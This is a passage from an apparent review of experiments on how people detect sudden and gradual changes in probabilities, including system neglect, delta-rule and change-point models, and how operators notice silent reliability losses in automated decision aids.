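These experiments measure the delay from a jump to the first adjustment in the right direction, but people make some of those adjustments by chance. Suppose an observer ignores the lights and moves the lever at random, once every ten flashes on average and equally often up and down. About half the time, the observer will move it in the right direction within 14 flashes of a jump. The average delay would be the same for a jump of .06 as for one of .64.

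Chance must account for many of the quick responses to small jumps, because no observer can reliably detect such a jump so soon. A step from .5 to .6 provides 0.02 nats of evidence per observation, or 0.3 nats after 15 observations, while an observer who tolerates one false alarm per 1,000 needs several nats. Someone who reported a change after seeing nine or more flashes of the favoured light in 15 would catch the step 61 percent of the time, but would also report a change in 30 percent of the 15-flash stretches without one.

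Hit rates need the same caution, because random reports can also count as hits. With changes every 200 draws on average, a person who reported a change at random once every 100 draws would report at least one before the next change in about two intervals out of three. Nine of Gallistel's participants did better than that, and people pressing at random would not also have given good estimates. But a hit rate of 77 percent is not far above what someone who guessed fairly often could get, so it means little without the false alarm rate.

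The delays are therefore best treated as a lower limit on how long people take to notice a change. They show that people respond quickly to big changes in a stream of outcomes, but they give little evidence that an operator would notice a ten-point loss of reliability within a dozen or so outcomes.

### A task in which the right answer is known

Robinson's and Gallistel's participants had to work out the probabilities for themselves. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, told people all the relevant numbers and compared their answers with the exact probability that a change had occurred.

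The task uses two bins of balls. The red bin holds mostly red balls, for example 60% red and 40% blue, and the blue bin holds the reverse proportions. The computer starts with the red bin. Before each draw, it switches to the blue bin with a fixed probability *q*, and it never switches back. Participants see ten balls, one at a time, and after each ball they estimate the probability that the switch has happened.

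Two numbers describe the system. One is *q*, which is the hazard rate. The other is the diagnosticity *d*, which is how many times more probable a blue ball is from the blue bin than from the red one. It is 1.5 for bins of 60 to 40 and 9 for bins of 90 to 10. If *o* stands for the odds that the switch has happened, the correct odds after the next blue ball are

*o*ₙₑw = *d* · (*o* + *q*) / (1 − *q*).

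After a red ball, the observer divides by *d* instead of multiplying. The fraction accounts for the chance that the computer switched just before the draw, and multiplying or dividing by *d* then accounts for the ball's color. The observer starts with *o* = 0 because the first bin is always red.

The same answer can be written in one piece for all *t* balls seen so far:

odds = [(1 − (1 − *q*)ᵗ) / (1 − *q*)ᵗ] × Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *d*^(*n*ⱼ).

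The part in square brackets gives the odds of a switch to someone who hasn't looked at the balls. In the sum, *n*ⱼ is the number of blue balls minus the number of red ones from ball *j* onwards, and *w*ⱼ is the probability that the switch came just before ball *j*, given that it has come at all:

*w*ⱼ = *q*(1 − *q*)ʲ⁻¹ / (1 − (1 − *q*)ᵗ).

The sum is needed because nobody knows when the switch came, so each possible date contributes in proportion to its probability.

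### System neglect

Massey and Wu proposed that people react mainly to the balls and too little to the system that produces them. They called this system neglect. Someone who neglected the system completely would respond to a blue ball the same way whether the bins were nearly alike or very different, and whether switches were rare or common.

Neglect of this kind leads people to overreact in some systems and underreact in others. When a system is stable and its signals are noisy, a blue ball is weak evidence of a change, so a moderate response is too strong. The same response is too weak when the system is unstable and its signals are precise, because the ball is then strong evidence. Overreaction should therefore be greatest in the first kind of system and underreaction in the second. This prediction is only about the difference between the systems, so it would hold even if people underreacted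 everywhere, as long as they underreacted more where signals were precise and changes frequent.

The idea comes from earlier work by Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, who distinguished the strength of evidence (how striking it is) from its weight (how reliable it is). Suppose a coin is biased 70 percent towards either heads or tails. Four heads in five tosses look more convincing than 32 heads in 60, but the longer series is better evidence because heads lead by four instead of three. Similarly, four errors in five labels from a recognition aid look alarming, but they give less evidence for the drop in case A (2.7 nats) than twenty errors in a hundred labels (4.4 nats), which look unremarkable.

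To measure neglect, Massey and Wu added two weights to the formula, replacing *q* in the square brackets with α*q*, and *d* with *d*^β. Both weights are 1 for a person who reasons correctly. A weight above 1 means the person gives that feature too much influence, and a weight below 1 means too little. Under system neglect, α should fall as changes become more frequent, and β should fall as signals become more precise.

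### What people did

In the first experiment, 40 people judged 18 series of ten balls each. The hazard rate ranged from .02 to .20 and the bins from 60/40 to 90/10. The fitted weights followed the predicted order throughout:

- α fell from 1.69 at a hazard rate of .02 to 0.50 at a rate of .20.
- β fell from 1.78 for the noisiest bins to 0.78 for the most precise.

Expressed as beliefs, these weights mean that people, on average, answered as if the hazard rate were about 3.4 percent when it was 2 percent, and about 10 percent when it was 20 percent. A tenfold difference in the true rate therefore produced only a threefold difference in the rate implied by their answers. They also treated bins of 60 to 40 as if they were about 67 to 33, and bins of 90 to 10 as if they were about 85 to 15.

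The table shows the two extreme conditions for a series that begins with one or two blue balls. The values in the second and fourth rows are calculated from the fitted weights and are not averages of actual answers.

| Probability that the switch has happened | Stable, noisy (*q* = .02, bins 60/40) | Unstable, precise (*q* = .20, bins 90/10) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer after one blue ball | 3% | 69% |
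| Answer implied by the weights | 7% | 38% |
| Correct answer after two blue balls | 7% | 96% |
| Answer implied by the weights | 18% | 82% |

In the stable, noisy system, people estimate the probability of a switch at more than twice its correct value. In the unstable, precise system, one blue ball should make them fairly sure that a switch has occurred, but they still think one is less likely than not.

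Massey and Wu also used a simpler measure, which compares how far each blue ball moved a person's answer with how far it should have moved it from that person's previous answer. By this measure, people underreacted in 11 of the 12 conditions. The median rise was 12 percentage points in the most unstable and precise condition, when it should have been 23, and 2 points in the most stable and noisy one, when it should have been 6. The shortfall in points is larger in the unstable condition, as system neglect predicts. Proportionally, however, people made about half the revision they should have in the unstable condition and only about two fifths in the stable one. This comparison of medians is rough, but it means that the step-by-step changes alone would be weak support for the theory.

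The second experiment is stronger evidence because it used series for which the correct answer after six balls was nearly the same in every system, at around 40, 50 or 60 percent. In one stable, noisy system (*q* = .05, *d* = 1.5), three red balls came first and then three blue ones, and the correct answer was 41 percent. In an unstable, precise system (*q* = .15, *d* = 4), the colours ran red, red, blue, red, blue, red, and the correct answer was 41 or 42 percent. The first series looks much more like a change. If people's errors were random, their answers should have been off by about the same amount in both systems. Instead, the 32 participants tended to overestimate the chance of a switch when the balls looked like a change but the system was stable and noisy, and to underestimate it when the system was unstable and precise but the balls didn't look like a change. This pattern held in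 23 of 27 comparisons between conditions.

### Judging a probability and making a choice

Operators seldom state a probability. They accept a label or check it, so their task is closer to the one in the third experiment, where 50 people predicted the colour of the next ball. Participants earned nine cents for each correct prediction and immediately learned whether they had been right.

People changed their prediction from one ball to the next 16.1 percent of the time, when correct reasoning called for 11.3 percent. Their predictions were right 64 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the Bayesian calculation. They seemed to change their choices too readily, whereas different people in the corresponding group, who gave probabilities, had seemed to adjust too little. Massey and Wu suggest that people who give a number tend to stay close to their last one, while a choice between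 two colours allows no small adjustments. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it. An operator might likewise adjust an estimate of the aid's reliability too little, yet start checking labels too soon.

The third experiment also measured how strong the evidence of a switch was when each person first predicted a blue ball. The correct probability of a switch at that point averaged 11 percent in the most stable, noisy system and 90 percent in the most unstable, precise system, although a sensible threshold would be the same in both.

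Part of this gap may come from the counting method, which has the same weakness as Robinson's delays. In a bin of 60 red balls and 40 blue ones, two draws in five are blue even before any switch. A person who sometimes predicts blue, to match how often it comes up, will soon make a first blue prediction without believing that anything has changed. People have much less reason to do this with a 90/10 bin. The 11 percent figure therefore probably makes people seem easier to convince of a change than they are, though the fitted weights from this experiment show the same tendency as those from the other two.

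### A replication, and other explanations

Wang, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, repeated the task with 30 people in a brain scanner, using hazard rates of .01, .05 and .10 and the same three kinds of bin. Participants again overreacted most when signals were noisy and the system was stable, and underreacted when signals were precise and the system was unstable. To isolate brain activity linked to judging change, the researchers had another 30 people make the same judgements with no switch possible, and 30 more only type in numbers.

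One of the three scientists, George Wu, also co-wrote the 2005 paper, so the replication is not fully independent. The journal's editors also note that other habits could produce similar answers. People might pull every number they hear towards the average of the numbers in the experiment, or avoid extreme answers when reporting what they think.

Which of these explanations is right matters for operators. If people drift towards the average of the many systems they have just seen, the bias should weaken in someone who works with one aid for months, because they have only one system to average over. If people neglect the system because errors are vivid and error rates are not, the bias should persist in any job. Massey and Wu mention early studies in which each participant stayed in a single system throughout. Experience helped a little, and not in every condition, which makes it less likely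 that averaging explains all of the bias.

### Which system does a fielded classifier resemble?

A recognition aid that loses ten points of reliability resembles the stable, noisy system, but is noisier and more stable than any that these researchers tested. After a switch, each ball from the noisiest bins carries an average of 0.081 nats of information. Each outcome in case A carries 0.044, a little over half as much. If the aid gets a new version every 30 days and its operator learns 20 outcomes a day, there is one update per 600 outcomes. Even if every update changed the aid's reliability, the hazard rate would be .0017, about a sixth of the lowest rate that Wang and colleagues used.

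If the pattern extends that far, operators will read too much into short runs of errors. Suppose an aid known to be good makes three errors in a row. If the hazard rate is 0.17 percent per outcome, the correct probability that the aid's accuracy has dropped to 80 percent is about 2 percent. An operator who expected a hazard rate of 3.4 percent, as people in the most stable condition of the first experiment seemed to, would put that probability at 34 percent. We can't tell from the experiments whether people would adapt to rates so far below those in the laboratory.

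Overreaction doesn't make an operator good at noticing real changes. An operator who reported a change after any two errors in a row would detect the change in case A after an average of 30 outcomes, twice as fast as the ideal observer. But with an unchanged aid, the same operator would raise a false alarm about every 110 outcomes, or more than once a week at 20 outcomes a day. Waiting for three errors in a row would reduce false alarms to one in about 1,110 outcomes, but would increase the average delay to 155 outcomes. That is about two and a half times as long as the ideal observer takes with a similar rate of false alarms, because the rule ignores errors that aren't part of a run of three.

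Changes that combine an unstable setting with precise signals are much rarer in practice. An update that cut reliability from 90 to 50 percent would give about 0.51 nats of evidence per outcome, close to the middle bins of 75 to 25, where people weighed the signals nearly correctly. To match the most precise bins, reliability would have to fall from 90 to 10 percent, which might happen if a faulty update swapped the words "military" and "civilian". An operator would certainly notice that, though perhaps an outcome or two later than the evidence would have allowed.

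More frequent updates alone would not put an aid in those conditions. Even with the daily retraining that Cruickshank and Kohtz consider possible, an operator who observed 20 outcomes a day would face a hazard rate of at most .05, well within the range of the experiments. The loss in case A would be just as noisy. Operators would have better reason to suspect a change, but they would learn no more from each error than before.

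Higher stakes may not correct these biases. In 1979, Donald Barry and Gordon Pitz varied the payoffs for detecting change and found that people's behaviour stayed largely the same, according to Massey and Wu's review of earlier experiments. Massey and Wu found both overreaction and underreaction across the older studies. People usually responded in the right direction but allowed too little for differences between situations. Laboratory rewards are small, though, and an operator who fears hitting a civilian vehicle may respond more strongly.

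### Differences between people

In *Prediction and Change Detection*, Mark Steyvers and Scott Brown (2005) found that some people detected too many changes while others missed real ones. Both groups predicted worse than they could have. Averaging their results can hide these opposite errors. A general warning to be more alert to change would help people who miss changes but harm those who already detect too many.

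Pay in Massey and Wu's first experiment suggests how much people differ. Participants earned between $6.60 and $14.67, depending on how close their probabilities came to the truth. Someone who gave the correct probability every time would have earned between $12.72 and $15.38, depending on the luck of the series. Luck therefore accounts for a spread of less than $3, while the actual spread was about $8.

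Chance alone could explain the spread in accuracy on the prediction task. Accuracy ranged from 59 to 73 percent, which Massey and Wu describe as considerable variation, but each person made only 180 predictions. If 50 equally skilled people each had a 64 percent chance of being right every time, the best and worst of them would still differ by about 16 points, compared with the 14 observed. An employer who ranked operators by their scores on a test of that length would mostly be measuring luck.

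System neglect seems to be common but not universal. In the second experiment, 29 of the 32 participants showed the predicted order in more than half of their 27 comparisons. Individual totals ranged from 5 to 27, so at least one person showed nearly the opposite pattern. Correcting an individual operator's judgments for the average bias is therefore risky, because that operator may not have it.

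### Whether practice helps

Practice helped somewhat in Massey and Wu's first experiment. Participants neglected the system most during the first four series, when they gave low hazard rates much more weight than they did later. They did better over the remaining 14 series, without clearly improving further, and still showed substantial neglect at the end. They were comfortable with probability and had taken a median of three university courses in mathematics or statistics, so a lack of basic training is unlikely to explain the remaining errors.

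Those participants also had much better feedback than an operator is likely to get. After every ten balls, the computer showed them whether the switch had happened, when it had happened and how much money they had made or lost. They got this feedback 18 times in about an hour. An operator whose aid gets a new version every month would need a year and a half to see 18 versions. Even then, to learn how to judge changes, the operator would need to know not only whether individual labels were right but also which versions had been worse and from what date, which nobody reports after a silent change.

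## How well people notice a gradual change, and why it is harder

In the experiments on sudden jumps, the hidden probability stayed constant between jumps. Matthew Ricci and Charles Gallistel ran a similar task in 2017 with a probability that changed smoothly. Nine people each drew 10,000 red or green rings from a box on a computer screen and used a slider to estimate the share of green rings in the box. The researchers told them that the share would change without warning, but not whether it would change suddenly or gradually.

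For four of the nine participants, the share rose and fell in a regular wave between 0 and 100 percent every 200 draws. For the other five, it stayed level for long stretches and then moved gradually to a new value at unpredictable times. After the share turned or began to move, the median participant took 29 draws to move the slider in the right direction. The average was 31.5 draws for the regular wave and 41.2 for the irregular changes. People who saw the wave followed every turn, and the others followed 86 percent of the irregular changes. Some irregular changes were impossible to detect because they were too small or the next change came too soon.

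### What the delay of 29 draws measures

The median delay after sudden jumps was about ten draws, roughly a third of the 31.5 draws for gradual changes, but the two delays don't start from comparable moments. A jump happens on one draw, while a smooth change has no single starting draw. Ricci and Gallistel counted from the peaks and troughs of the share of green rings, and from the points where it began or stopped moving. The share changes most slowly at these moments. Ten draws after a peak, it has fallen only from 100 to 97.6 percent. The first red ring appears about 20 draws after the peak on average. Until then, a person whose slider is at the top has no reason to lower it, so most of the 31.5 draws passed with almost no visible sign of the change.

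The ten draws were also how long people took to press a button reporting a change. Ricci and Gallistel removed that button, because a share that is always moving has no single change to report. They measured delays from slider movements, some of which would have gone the right way by chance. People who saw the wave moved the slider about once every 13 draws. If they had moved it up or down at random, they would have moved it in the right direction after about 25 draws, sooner than they actually did. The other group moved it about once every 29 draws, and random movement at that pace would have seemed to follow nearly four in five changes that came 200 draws apart.

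Accuracy is better evidence that people followed the changes. Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2024), in *Further perceptions of probability*, calculate that the wave group's sliders were off by 16 percentage points on average. A slider left at 50 percent throughout would have been off by 32.

All four people who saw the wave also noticed it and said afterwards, without prompting, that the share had gone up and down periodically. By then it had swung through its full range about 45 times, at an average of one percentage point per draw. That is 50 times as fast as the decline in case B, which happens only once and covers ten points. Expecting drift can also mislead people. When the researchers fixed the share at 50 percent for the last 1,000 draws, two of the four mostly left their sliders alone, but the other two kept moving them widely.

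Nobody moved the slider after every draw. People often left it in place for dozens of draws, and once for 711. They left it in place for an average of 30 draws while the share was steady and 27 while it was gradually changing, so the change hardly prompted them to adjust sooner.

### Gradual and abrupt changes for the same people

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A New Explanation for the Frog-in-the-Pan Phenomenon*, tested 109 students on both gradual and abrupt changes in one experiment. (This Liang is not the statistician who studied changes that keep developing.) The title refers to the story of the frog that stays in slowly heating water. In finance, the phrase describes investors who respond less to information that arrives in many small pieces than to information that arrives in a few large ones.

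On each trial, participants predicted a number between 0 and 50 and then saw the actual number. The numbers varied around a hidden average, with a standard deviation of 1.7. That average moved by 5 every ten trials in the gradual block and by 10 every twenty trials in the abrupt block. The researchers measured each person's learning rate, which is how far their next prediction moved as a fraction of their last error. Someone who predicts 25, sees 35 and then predicts 32 has a learning rate of .7.

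The learning rate averaged .69 after a jump and .53 during gradual change. Predictions missed by 10.5 on average when the number jumped and by 2.6 when it moved gradually. People also took longer to make a simple button press just after a jump (1.1 seconds instead of 0.85), which the researchers interpret as a sign of surprise.

In the gradual block, the learning rate was also .53 on trials where the numbers only fluctuated at random, so people responded no more strongly to a steady trend than to noise. They still kept up with the trend because it was slow, and correcting about half of each error was enough to stay close to it.

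The experiment doesn't show whether people responded to the suddenness of a change or to its size, because each abrupt step was twice as large as a gradual one. Learning rates rose sharply once an error exceeded about 5.3, and errors that large came almost entirely from the jumps. Separating the two would require a jump and a drift of the same size, or a large jump that people expected. The button-press result has a similar problem. Participants pressed the button in response to a letter on a green rectangle, whose width showed the size of their last error. They pressed more slowly after a jump, which might reflect surprise or might reflect the rectangle being about four times as wide.

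Offerman and colleagues came closer to holding the size of the change constant, in an experiment that Liang and colleagues review. Participants decided how much to contribute to a common pool, and the experimenters subsidised contributions. Contributions rose by 2.86 when the subsidy rose quickly to 0.75, but by only 0.73 when it rose progressively. Participants could read the subsidy on the screen, so the gradual change was no harder to see. Giving them a simultaneous second task made little difference, which counts against inattention as the cause. Offerman's explanation is that rethinking a decision takes effort, so people keep the old one until they detect a substantial change. This is compatible with Yang's investment game, in which people made similar decisions after one large change and after a series of small ones, but took longer over the series.

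Gino and Bazerman studied a situation more like an operator's. One participant repeatedly estimated the number of coins in a jar, and another approved or rejected each estimate. The estimator earned 8 percent of every approved figure, which gave them a reason to inflate it. Approvers accepted inflated estimates more readily when the inflation grew step by step than when it came all at once. The proposed reason is that people judge each estimate against the ones they have already accepted. An operator who accepts an aid's labels one at a time may likewise compare today's errors with last week's instead of with the aid's performance when it was new. However, the study doesn't show whether approvers failed to notice the inflation, because they may have noticed it and approved the estimates anyway.

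### Choosing while a probability slides

Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez (2022), in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, studied choices instead of estimates. Online, 525 people each chose 100 times between two unlabelled buttons. One always gave 250 points, and the other gave either 500 points or nothing. For some participants, the chance of getting 500 points fell from 100 percent to almost zero, by one percentage point per trial, and for others it rose in the same way. The two buttons were equally good at trial 50, so the best policy was to switch once, at that point.

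How well people chose depended heavily on the direction of the change. In the second half, people whose risky button was getting worse chose the better option about two thirds of the time. People whose risky button was getting better chose the better option only about half the time, and they didn't choose it on most trials until after trial 75.

One explanation is that people who give up on a bad button never see it improve. To test this, the researchers showed some participants what the button they hadn't chosen would have paid. This reduced the difference between the two directions from 23 percentage points to 12. An earlier experiment with a similar design, *Choice adaptation to increasing and decreasing event probabilities*, also found that adaptation depended on the direction of change, and linked this to how willing people were to explore both options.

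An aid that slowly gets worse while an operator relies on it corresponds to the falling probability, which is the easier change to notice. It is harder to notice that an update has repaired an aid the operator has stopped using. But the probabilities in the experiment changed 50 times as fast as reliability in case B, and went from certainty to near impossibility.

Afterwards, Konstantinidis and colleagues asked participants whether one button had been better at one point in the game and worse at another. Those who had noticed the change chose better than those who had not, especially where the risky button was improving. They also placed the turning point fairly well, at around trial 40 if they had seen both payoffs and around trial 60 if they had seen only one. But the question implies that something changed, so it may have led some people to infer a change they hadn't noticed at the time.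 It's also unclear whether noticing the change led people to switch buttons or switching led them to conclude that something had changed.

Other research is more favourable about how people handle gradual change. In three experiments, *Learning in a changing environment* had people predict an outcome from several cues while the relation between them changed either abruptly or gradually. Participants responded to both kinds of change, showed good insight into what they had learned, and gave no sign of adapting to the two in qualitatively different ways. This is evidence against the idea that people cannot notice slow change. However, people may adapt to both kinds of change through the same learning process and still be much less aware of one than of the other.

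*Environmental dynamics shape human learning* compares sudden jumps in a hidden value with a random walk, in which the value moves a little at every step. It reports that people adjusted their learning to each, much as a Bayesian calculation would. A reviewer questioned this because participants sometimes left their estimate unchanged, whereas the calculation would always correct at least about a fifth of each error with jumps and half with a random walk. Despite this doubt, the study suggests that people can cope with gradual change once they have learned that it is normal.

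### Four models of how people update

The results above are easier to interpret with a specific account of what people do after each outcome. Psychologists have proposed several, which make different predictions about a slow decline.

**The delta rule.** *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* writes this rule for a person who receives advice from an automated aid:

*r*ₜ = *r*ₜ₋₁ + α(*AC*ₜ − *r*ₜ₋₁)

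Here *r* is the person's estimate of the aid's reliability, *AC* is 1 if the latest advice was correct and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. The operator in the earlier example, whose estimate moves by one fiftieth of each gap, has a learning rate of .02. The person doesn't need to remember any individual outcome, because the estimate is an average in which older outcomes count for less.

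The same paper also covers people who believe that the aid never changes and so count every outcome equally. If such a person had already seen 1,000 outcomes from an aid that is 90 percent correct, the first hundred outcomes in case A would lower their estimate only to about 89 percent. The estimate of the operator with the learning rate of .02 would fall to about 81 percent.

Any fixed learning rate is a compromise between keeping the estimate steady and adjusting quickly after a jump. With a low rate, the estimate is slow to catch up, as *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* illustrates with a stock price that suddenly doubles. A high rate shortens that delay but makes the estimate swing with every chance error.

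**A learning rate that rises with surprise.** Nassar and colleagues proposed that people raise their learning rate when an outcome suggests that something has changed. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* gives the equations:

α = Ω + (1 − Ω)τ, with Ω = *UH* / (*UH* + *N*(1 − *H*))

Ω is the probability that a change has just happened. *H* is the hazard rate, *U* is the probability of the latest outcome if there was a change, and *N* is its probability if there wasn't. τ is how uncertain the person already was about the estimate.

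For example, suppose the hazard rate is .1, τ is .1, and numbers normally fall within about 10 of the estimate (one standard deviation) but could land anywhere from 0 to 300 after a change. A miss of 10 gives a learning rate of .11, a miss of 30 gives .51, and a miss of 40 gives .97, which means the person almost starts again from the latest number. If the hidden average rises by 0.2 with each number, the estimate trails it by only about 2, which is small compared with the normal scatter. After 100 numbers the average has moved by 20, but the drift has rarely, if ever, caused a surprise.

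The rule works differently for labels that are either right or wrong, because a single error is never very surprising. Suppose an operator's aid has been 90 percent correct, and a new version, which could have any reliability, arrives every 600 outcomes. After one error, Ω is still below 1 percent. Foucault and Meyniel (2024), in *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities*, confirmed the difference with 96 people. When a hidden position jumped, participants' learning rate rose to nearly 1 at the first observation. When a hidden probability jumped, the learning rate rose more smoothly and was still raised at the eighth observation. In the probability task, it depended mainly on people's uncertainty about their estimate and less on their surprise at individual outcomes. Liang and colleagues' account of surprise therefore can't simply be applied to an operator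 who counts right and wrong labels, though it may fit one who watches a confidence score.

**"If it ain't broke, don't fix it."** Gallistel and colleagues proposed a model in which people leave an estimate alone until it clearly fails. It has two stages:

1. After each outcome, compare the current estimate with the results since the last recorded change. Multiply the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them by the number of outcomes. If the product is below a threshold, do nothing.
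2. If it is above the threshold, choose the best of three explanations. Either a new change has occurred, or the last recorded change was a mistake, or nothing has changed and the estimate was merely imprecise. Then revise the estimate to match.

The first explanation predicts occasional large corrections, and the third predicts many small ones. The second accounts for people who withdraw a report of change after seeing more draws. To do so, the model must include some memory of the sequence, which is its most disputed assumption.

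The first stage is much slower to respond to drift. With a threshold of 2 nats, an estimate of 90 percent, and a record that begins when the change does, case A reaches the threshold after about 45 outcomes on average and case B after about 340. Case B takes more than seven times as long, whereas the ideal observer needs only about three times as long for the drift as for the jump. The model is slower because it averages the latest outcomes with earlier, better ones. Even when the first stage responds to a slow decline, the second stage may attribute the difference to an imprecise estimate, since no single date separates good results from bad.

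**Trial-by-trial learning with a response threshold.** In an earlier article that also begins with the words *Further perceptions of probability*, Forsgren and colleagues defended models in which people learn from every outcome. They combined a delta rule, which updates the person's private estimate after every draw, with a separate process that determines when the person moves the slider. The person reports a new figure only once enough evidence has built up that the old one is off. An operator who worked this way in case B might say "90 percent" for weeks, then "87", then "84", but these steps would come from the reporting, since the operator's private estimate would have been falling all along.

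### Why a person can follow a decline without noticing it

A person who follows the delta rule at a learning rate of .05 adapts almost perfectly to case B. Reliability falls by .0002 per outcome, and the person's estimate comes to lag it by .0002/.05, or .004. When the aid is 85 percent reliable, the person expects 85.4 percent. Even at a learning rate of .02, the gap is only .01. In case A, the gap is .10 on the morning after the update. At a learning rate of .05, it shrinks by a twentieth with every outcome and takes about 63 outcomes to reach .004.

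A person can't tell the difference from a single error, because an error is equally surprising in both cases if they expect 90 percent. The cases differ in how many more errors occur than the person expects. The table compares someone who keeps updating their estimate with someone who sticks to the original 90 percent.

| Average number of errors | Case A, first 100 outcomes | Case B, 500 outcomes |
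|---|---|---|
| Errors the aid makes | 20 | 75 |
| Surplus for someone who still expects 90 percent | 10 | 25 |
| Surplus for someone who keeps updating (learning rate .05) | 2 | 2 |

Someone who keeps updating sees only about two more errors than expected in either case. In case A, most of them come within the first few dozen outcomes, while in case B they are spread over all 500, or 25 days at 20 outcomes a day. The number of errors in 500 outcomes varies by about eight either way by chance, so two extra errors are too few to notice.

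The estimate itself falls by ten points, which a person could in principle notice. But at this learning rate, it also fluctuates by about five points up or down when nothing has changed. In case A, it falls by about ten points within about 60 outcomes. In case B, it takes 300 outcomes to fall by six points, and the fluctuations hide each part of the decline.

To notice the decline as well as follow it, a person has to compare the present with the past, and a delta rule keeps no record of the past. The person in the bottom row of the table ends case B with an accurate opinion of the aid but has not noticed a change. The person who kept the estimate of 90 percent has been wrong for weeks, but has seen 25 more errors than expected and so is much better placed to report the decline.

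Research on memory suggests that gradual change may also distort people's memory of how things used to be. In an experiment with 32 students, *Statistical Computations Underlying the Dynamics of Memory Updating* found that an abrupt change prompts people to form a new memory, which protects the old one, while a gradual change modifies the old memory. If that also applies to opinions about an aid, an operator may not accurately remember how good the aid was before a slow decline, but should still remember this after an overnight drop.

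However, a good memory may not be enough to notice a change. *Memory representations during slow change blindness* (Frey, Koenig and colleagues, 2024) discusses how people miss obvious visual changes. It cites recent work in which observers remembered a scene both before and after a change but still missed it, apparently because they never compared the two. Similarly, an operator might remember that the aid seldom erred in spring and know that it errs often now, but not connect the two facts until someone asks.

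### What the dispute over steps has settled

Ricci and Gallistel argued that because people left the slider alone for long periods even while the share was changing smoothly, their perception of probability must itself change in steps. Gallistel's group also argued against the explanation that people simply didn't bother to make small corrections. Small corrections were the most common kind, and in simulations, a threshold for moving the slider that was high enough to produce such long pauses removed most of them.

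Forsgren and colleagues replied that this ruled out only a simple threshold. When evidence accumulates over time, even a small discrepancy can eventually trigger a movement. They found that their model, when fitted to the existing data, explained the data better than the two-stage model did. The long pauses therefore do not show that people stop learning between movements.

In 2024, the same researchers tested whether the steps were as universal as Ricci and Gallistel had claimed. Their main experiment had 60 participants, and the share rose and fell once every 500 draws. Some participants dragged the slider with the mouse and then clicked a button, as in the earlier studies, while for others the slider moved with the mouse. The researchers told half of the groups that the contents of the box might change and did not mention change to the rest.

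| | Slider moves with the mouse | Slider has to be dragged |
|---|---|---|
| **Average error, no mention of change** | .284 | .314 |
| **Average error, change mentioned** | .258 | .160 |
| **Draws between adjustments, no mention of change** | 7.9 | 39.6 |
| **Draws between adjustments, change mentioned** | 5.0 | 10.1 |

Ricci and Gallistel's participants had to drag the slider and knew about the change. Only the group with the same conditions reproduced their combination of accurate estimates and long pauses. Some very accurate people in the experiment adjusted their estimates often, so long pauses aren't necessary for accuracy.

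The effort of moving also does not fully explain why many participants updated in steps. This finding comes from *Estimate Maintenance is Somewhat but not Fully Explained by Motor Cost* (Schirmeister and Anderson, 2024), as summarized in *How Do We Update Our Probability Estimates* (Anderson, 2024). Some participants changed their estimate on nearly every trial and others rarely, even when this took them more time and effort.

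Stepwise updating is therefore common but not universal, and it depends partly on how people have to answer. It is still unclear whether people who answer in steps also think in steps. Forsgren and colleagues now consider both sides' original positions too simple. They argue that people track outcomes as they arrive, hold beliefs about how the process behaves, and decide separately when to revise their answer. A supervisor who asks operators to rate an aid every week cannot therefore assume that their opinion of it has stayed the same just because their rating has.

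The instructions matter more for noticing drift than the steps do. With the slider that had to be dragged, people who were told nothing about change had an average error of .314, about the same as the .318 they would have had by leaving the slider in the middle. In an earlier experiment with a faster wave and no mention of change, the average error was .328, slightly worse than never moving the slider.

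These people were not necessarily bad at detecting change. If the contents of a box are fixed, the right estimate is the average of all draws so far, which in this task stays fairly close to 50 percent after the first few hundred draws. In the main experiment, Forsgren and colleagues attribute only 13 to 20 percent of the error to estimates that lagged behind the true share. When they asked participants afterwards to draw how the share had moved, about 35 of the 60 drew some kind of back-and-forth pattern, although the request for a graph over time may have hinted that the share had changed.

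The benefit of mentioning change is less certain than the .314 and .160 suggest, because with the slider that moved with the mouse, it reduced the error only from .284 to .258. Still, an operator who assumes that software stays the same until told otherwise starts with the same belief as a person who thinks the box is fixed, and has a similar reason to treat a slow rise in errors as bad luck.

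## Measuring how large a loss of reliability operators notice

People who use an automated aid have their own work to do while they watch for changes, but they can often check the aid's answers, whereas nobody could check the hidden share of green rings. In the laboratory experiment closest to case A, people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that sometimes became less reliable without warning. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) reanalysed this experiment in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* to find out how large a loss of reliability had to be before people reported it. Three of them had published the experiment separately.

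### Silent losses of five and ten points

Sixty people each completed 12 scenarios. Each scenario began with a training phase, usually of 60 trials, in which the participant learned how reliable the aid was (75 or 90 percent). Over the next 100 trials, the aid's reliability either stayed the same or was lower by 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants checked the aid's individual outputs and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that its reliability had fallen and stayed down. The aid's errors were false alarms in half of the scenarios and misses in the other half. Button presses showed whether people noticed a change, not how much they trusted or relied on the aid.

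The loss was probably abrupt. Each scenario had a single loss, measured against the training phase, which suggests that reliability dropped between training and the next phase and then stayed level. But Tan and colleagues don't say on which trial the loss began, and they didn't compare sudden losses with slow ones. The results are therefore relevant to sudden losses (case A) but are little evidence about slow ones (case B).

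The researchers counted how many people had pressed the button by trials 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and fitted a curve for each point:

probability of a report = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *b* · loss)))

The loss is in percentage points. *a* determines the chance that people report a failure when nothing has changed, and *b* determines how much each point of loss raises that chance. For the aid that started at 90 percent, *a* is −2.359 and *b* is 0.514 after 100 trials, so the chance of a report is 9 percent with no loss and 55 percent with a 5-point loss. The table shows the chance that a typical participant has reported a failure, calculated the same way from the published values.

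| Trials so far | 90% aid, no loss | 90% aid, 5 points | 90% aid, 10 points | 75% aid, no loss | 75% aid, 5 points | 75% aid, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 3% | 14% | 2% | 5% | 14% |
| 40 | 2% | 13% | 53% | 7% | 21% | 49% |
| 60 | 4% | 28% | 79% | 14% | 40% | 73% |
| 80 | 6% | 43% | 89% | 22% | 56% | 85% |
| 100 | 9% | 55% | 94% | 31% | 68% | 91% |

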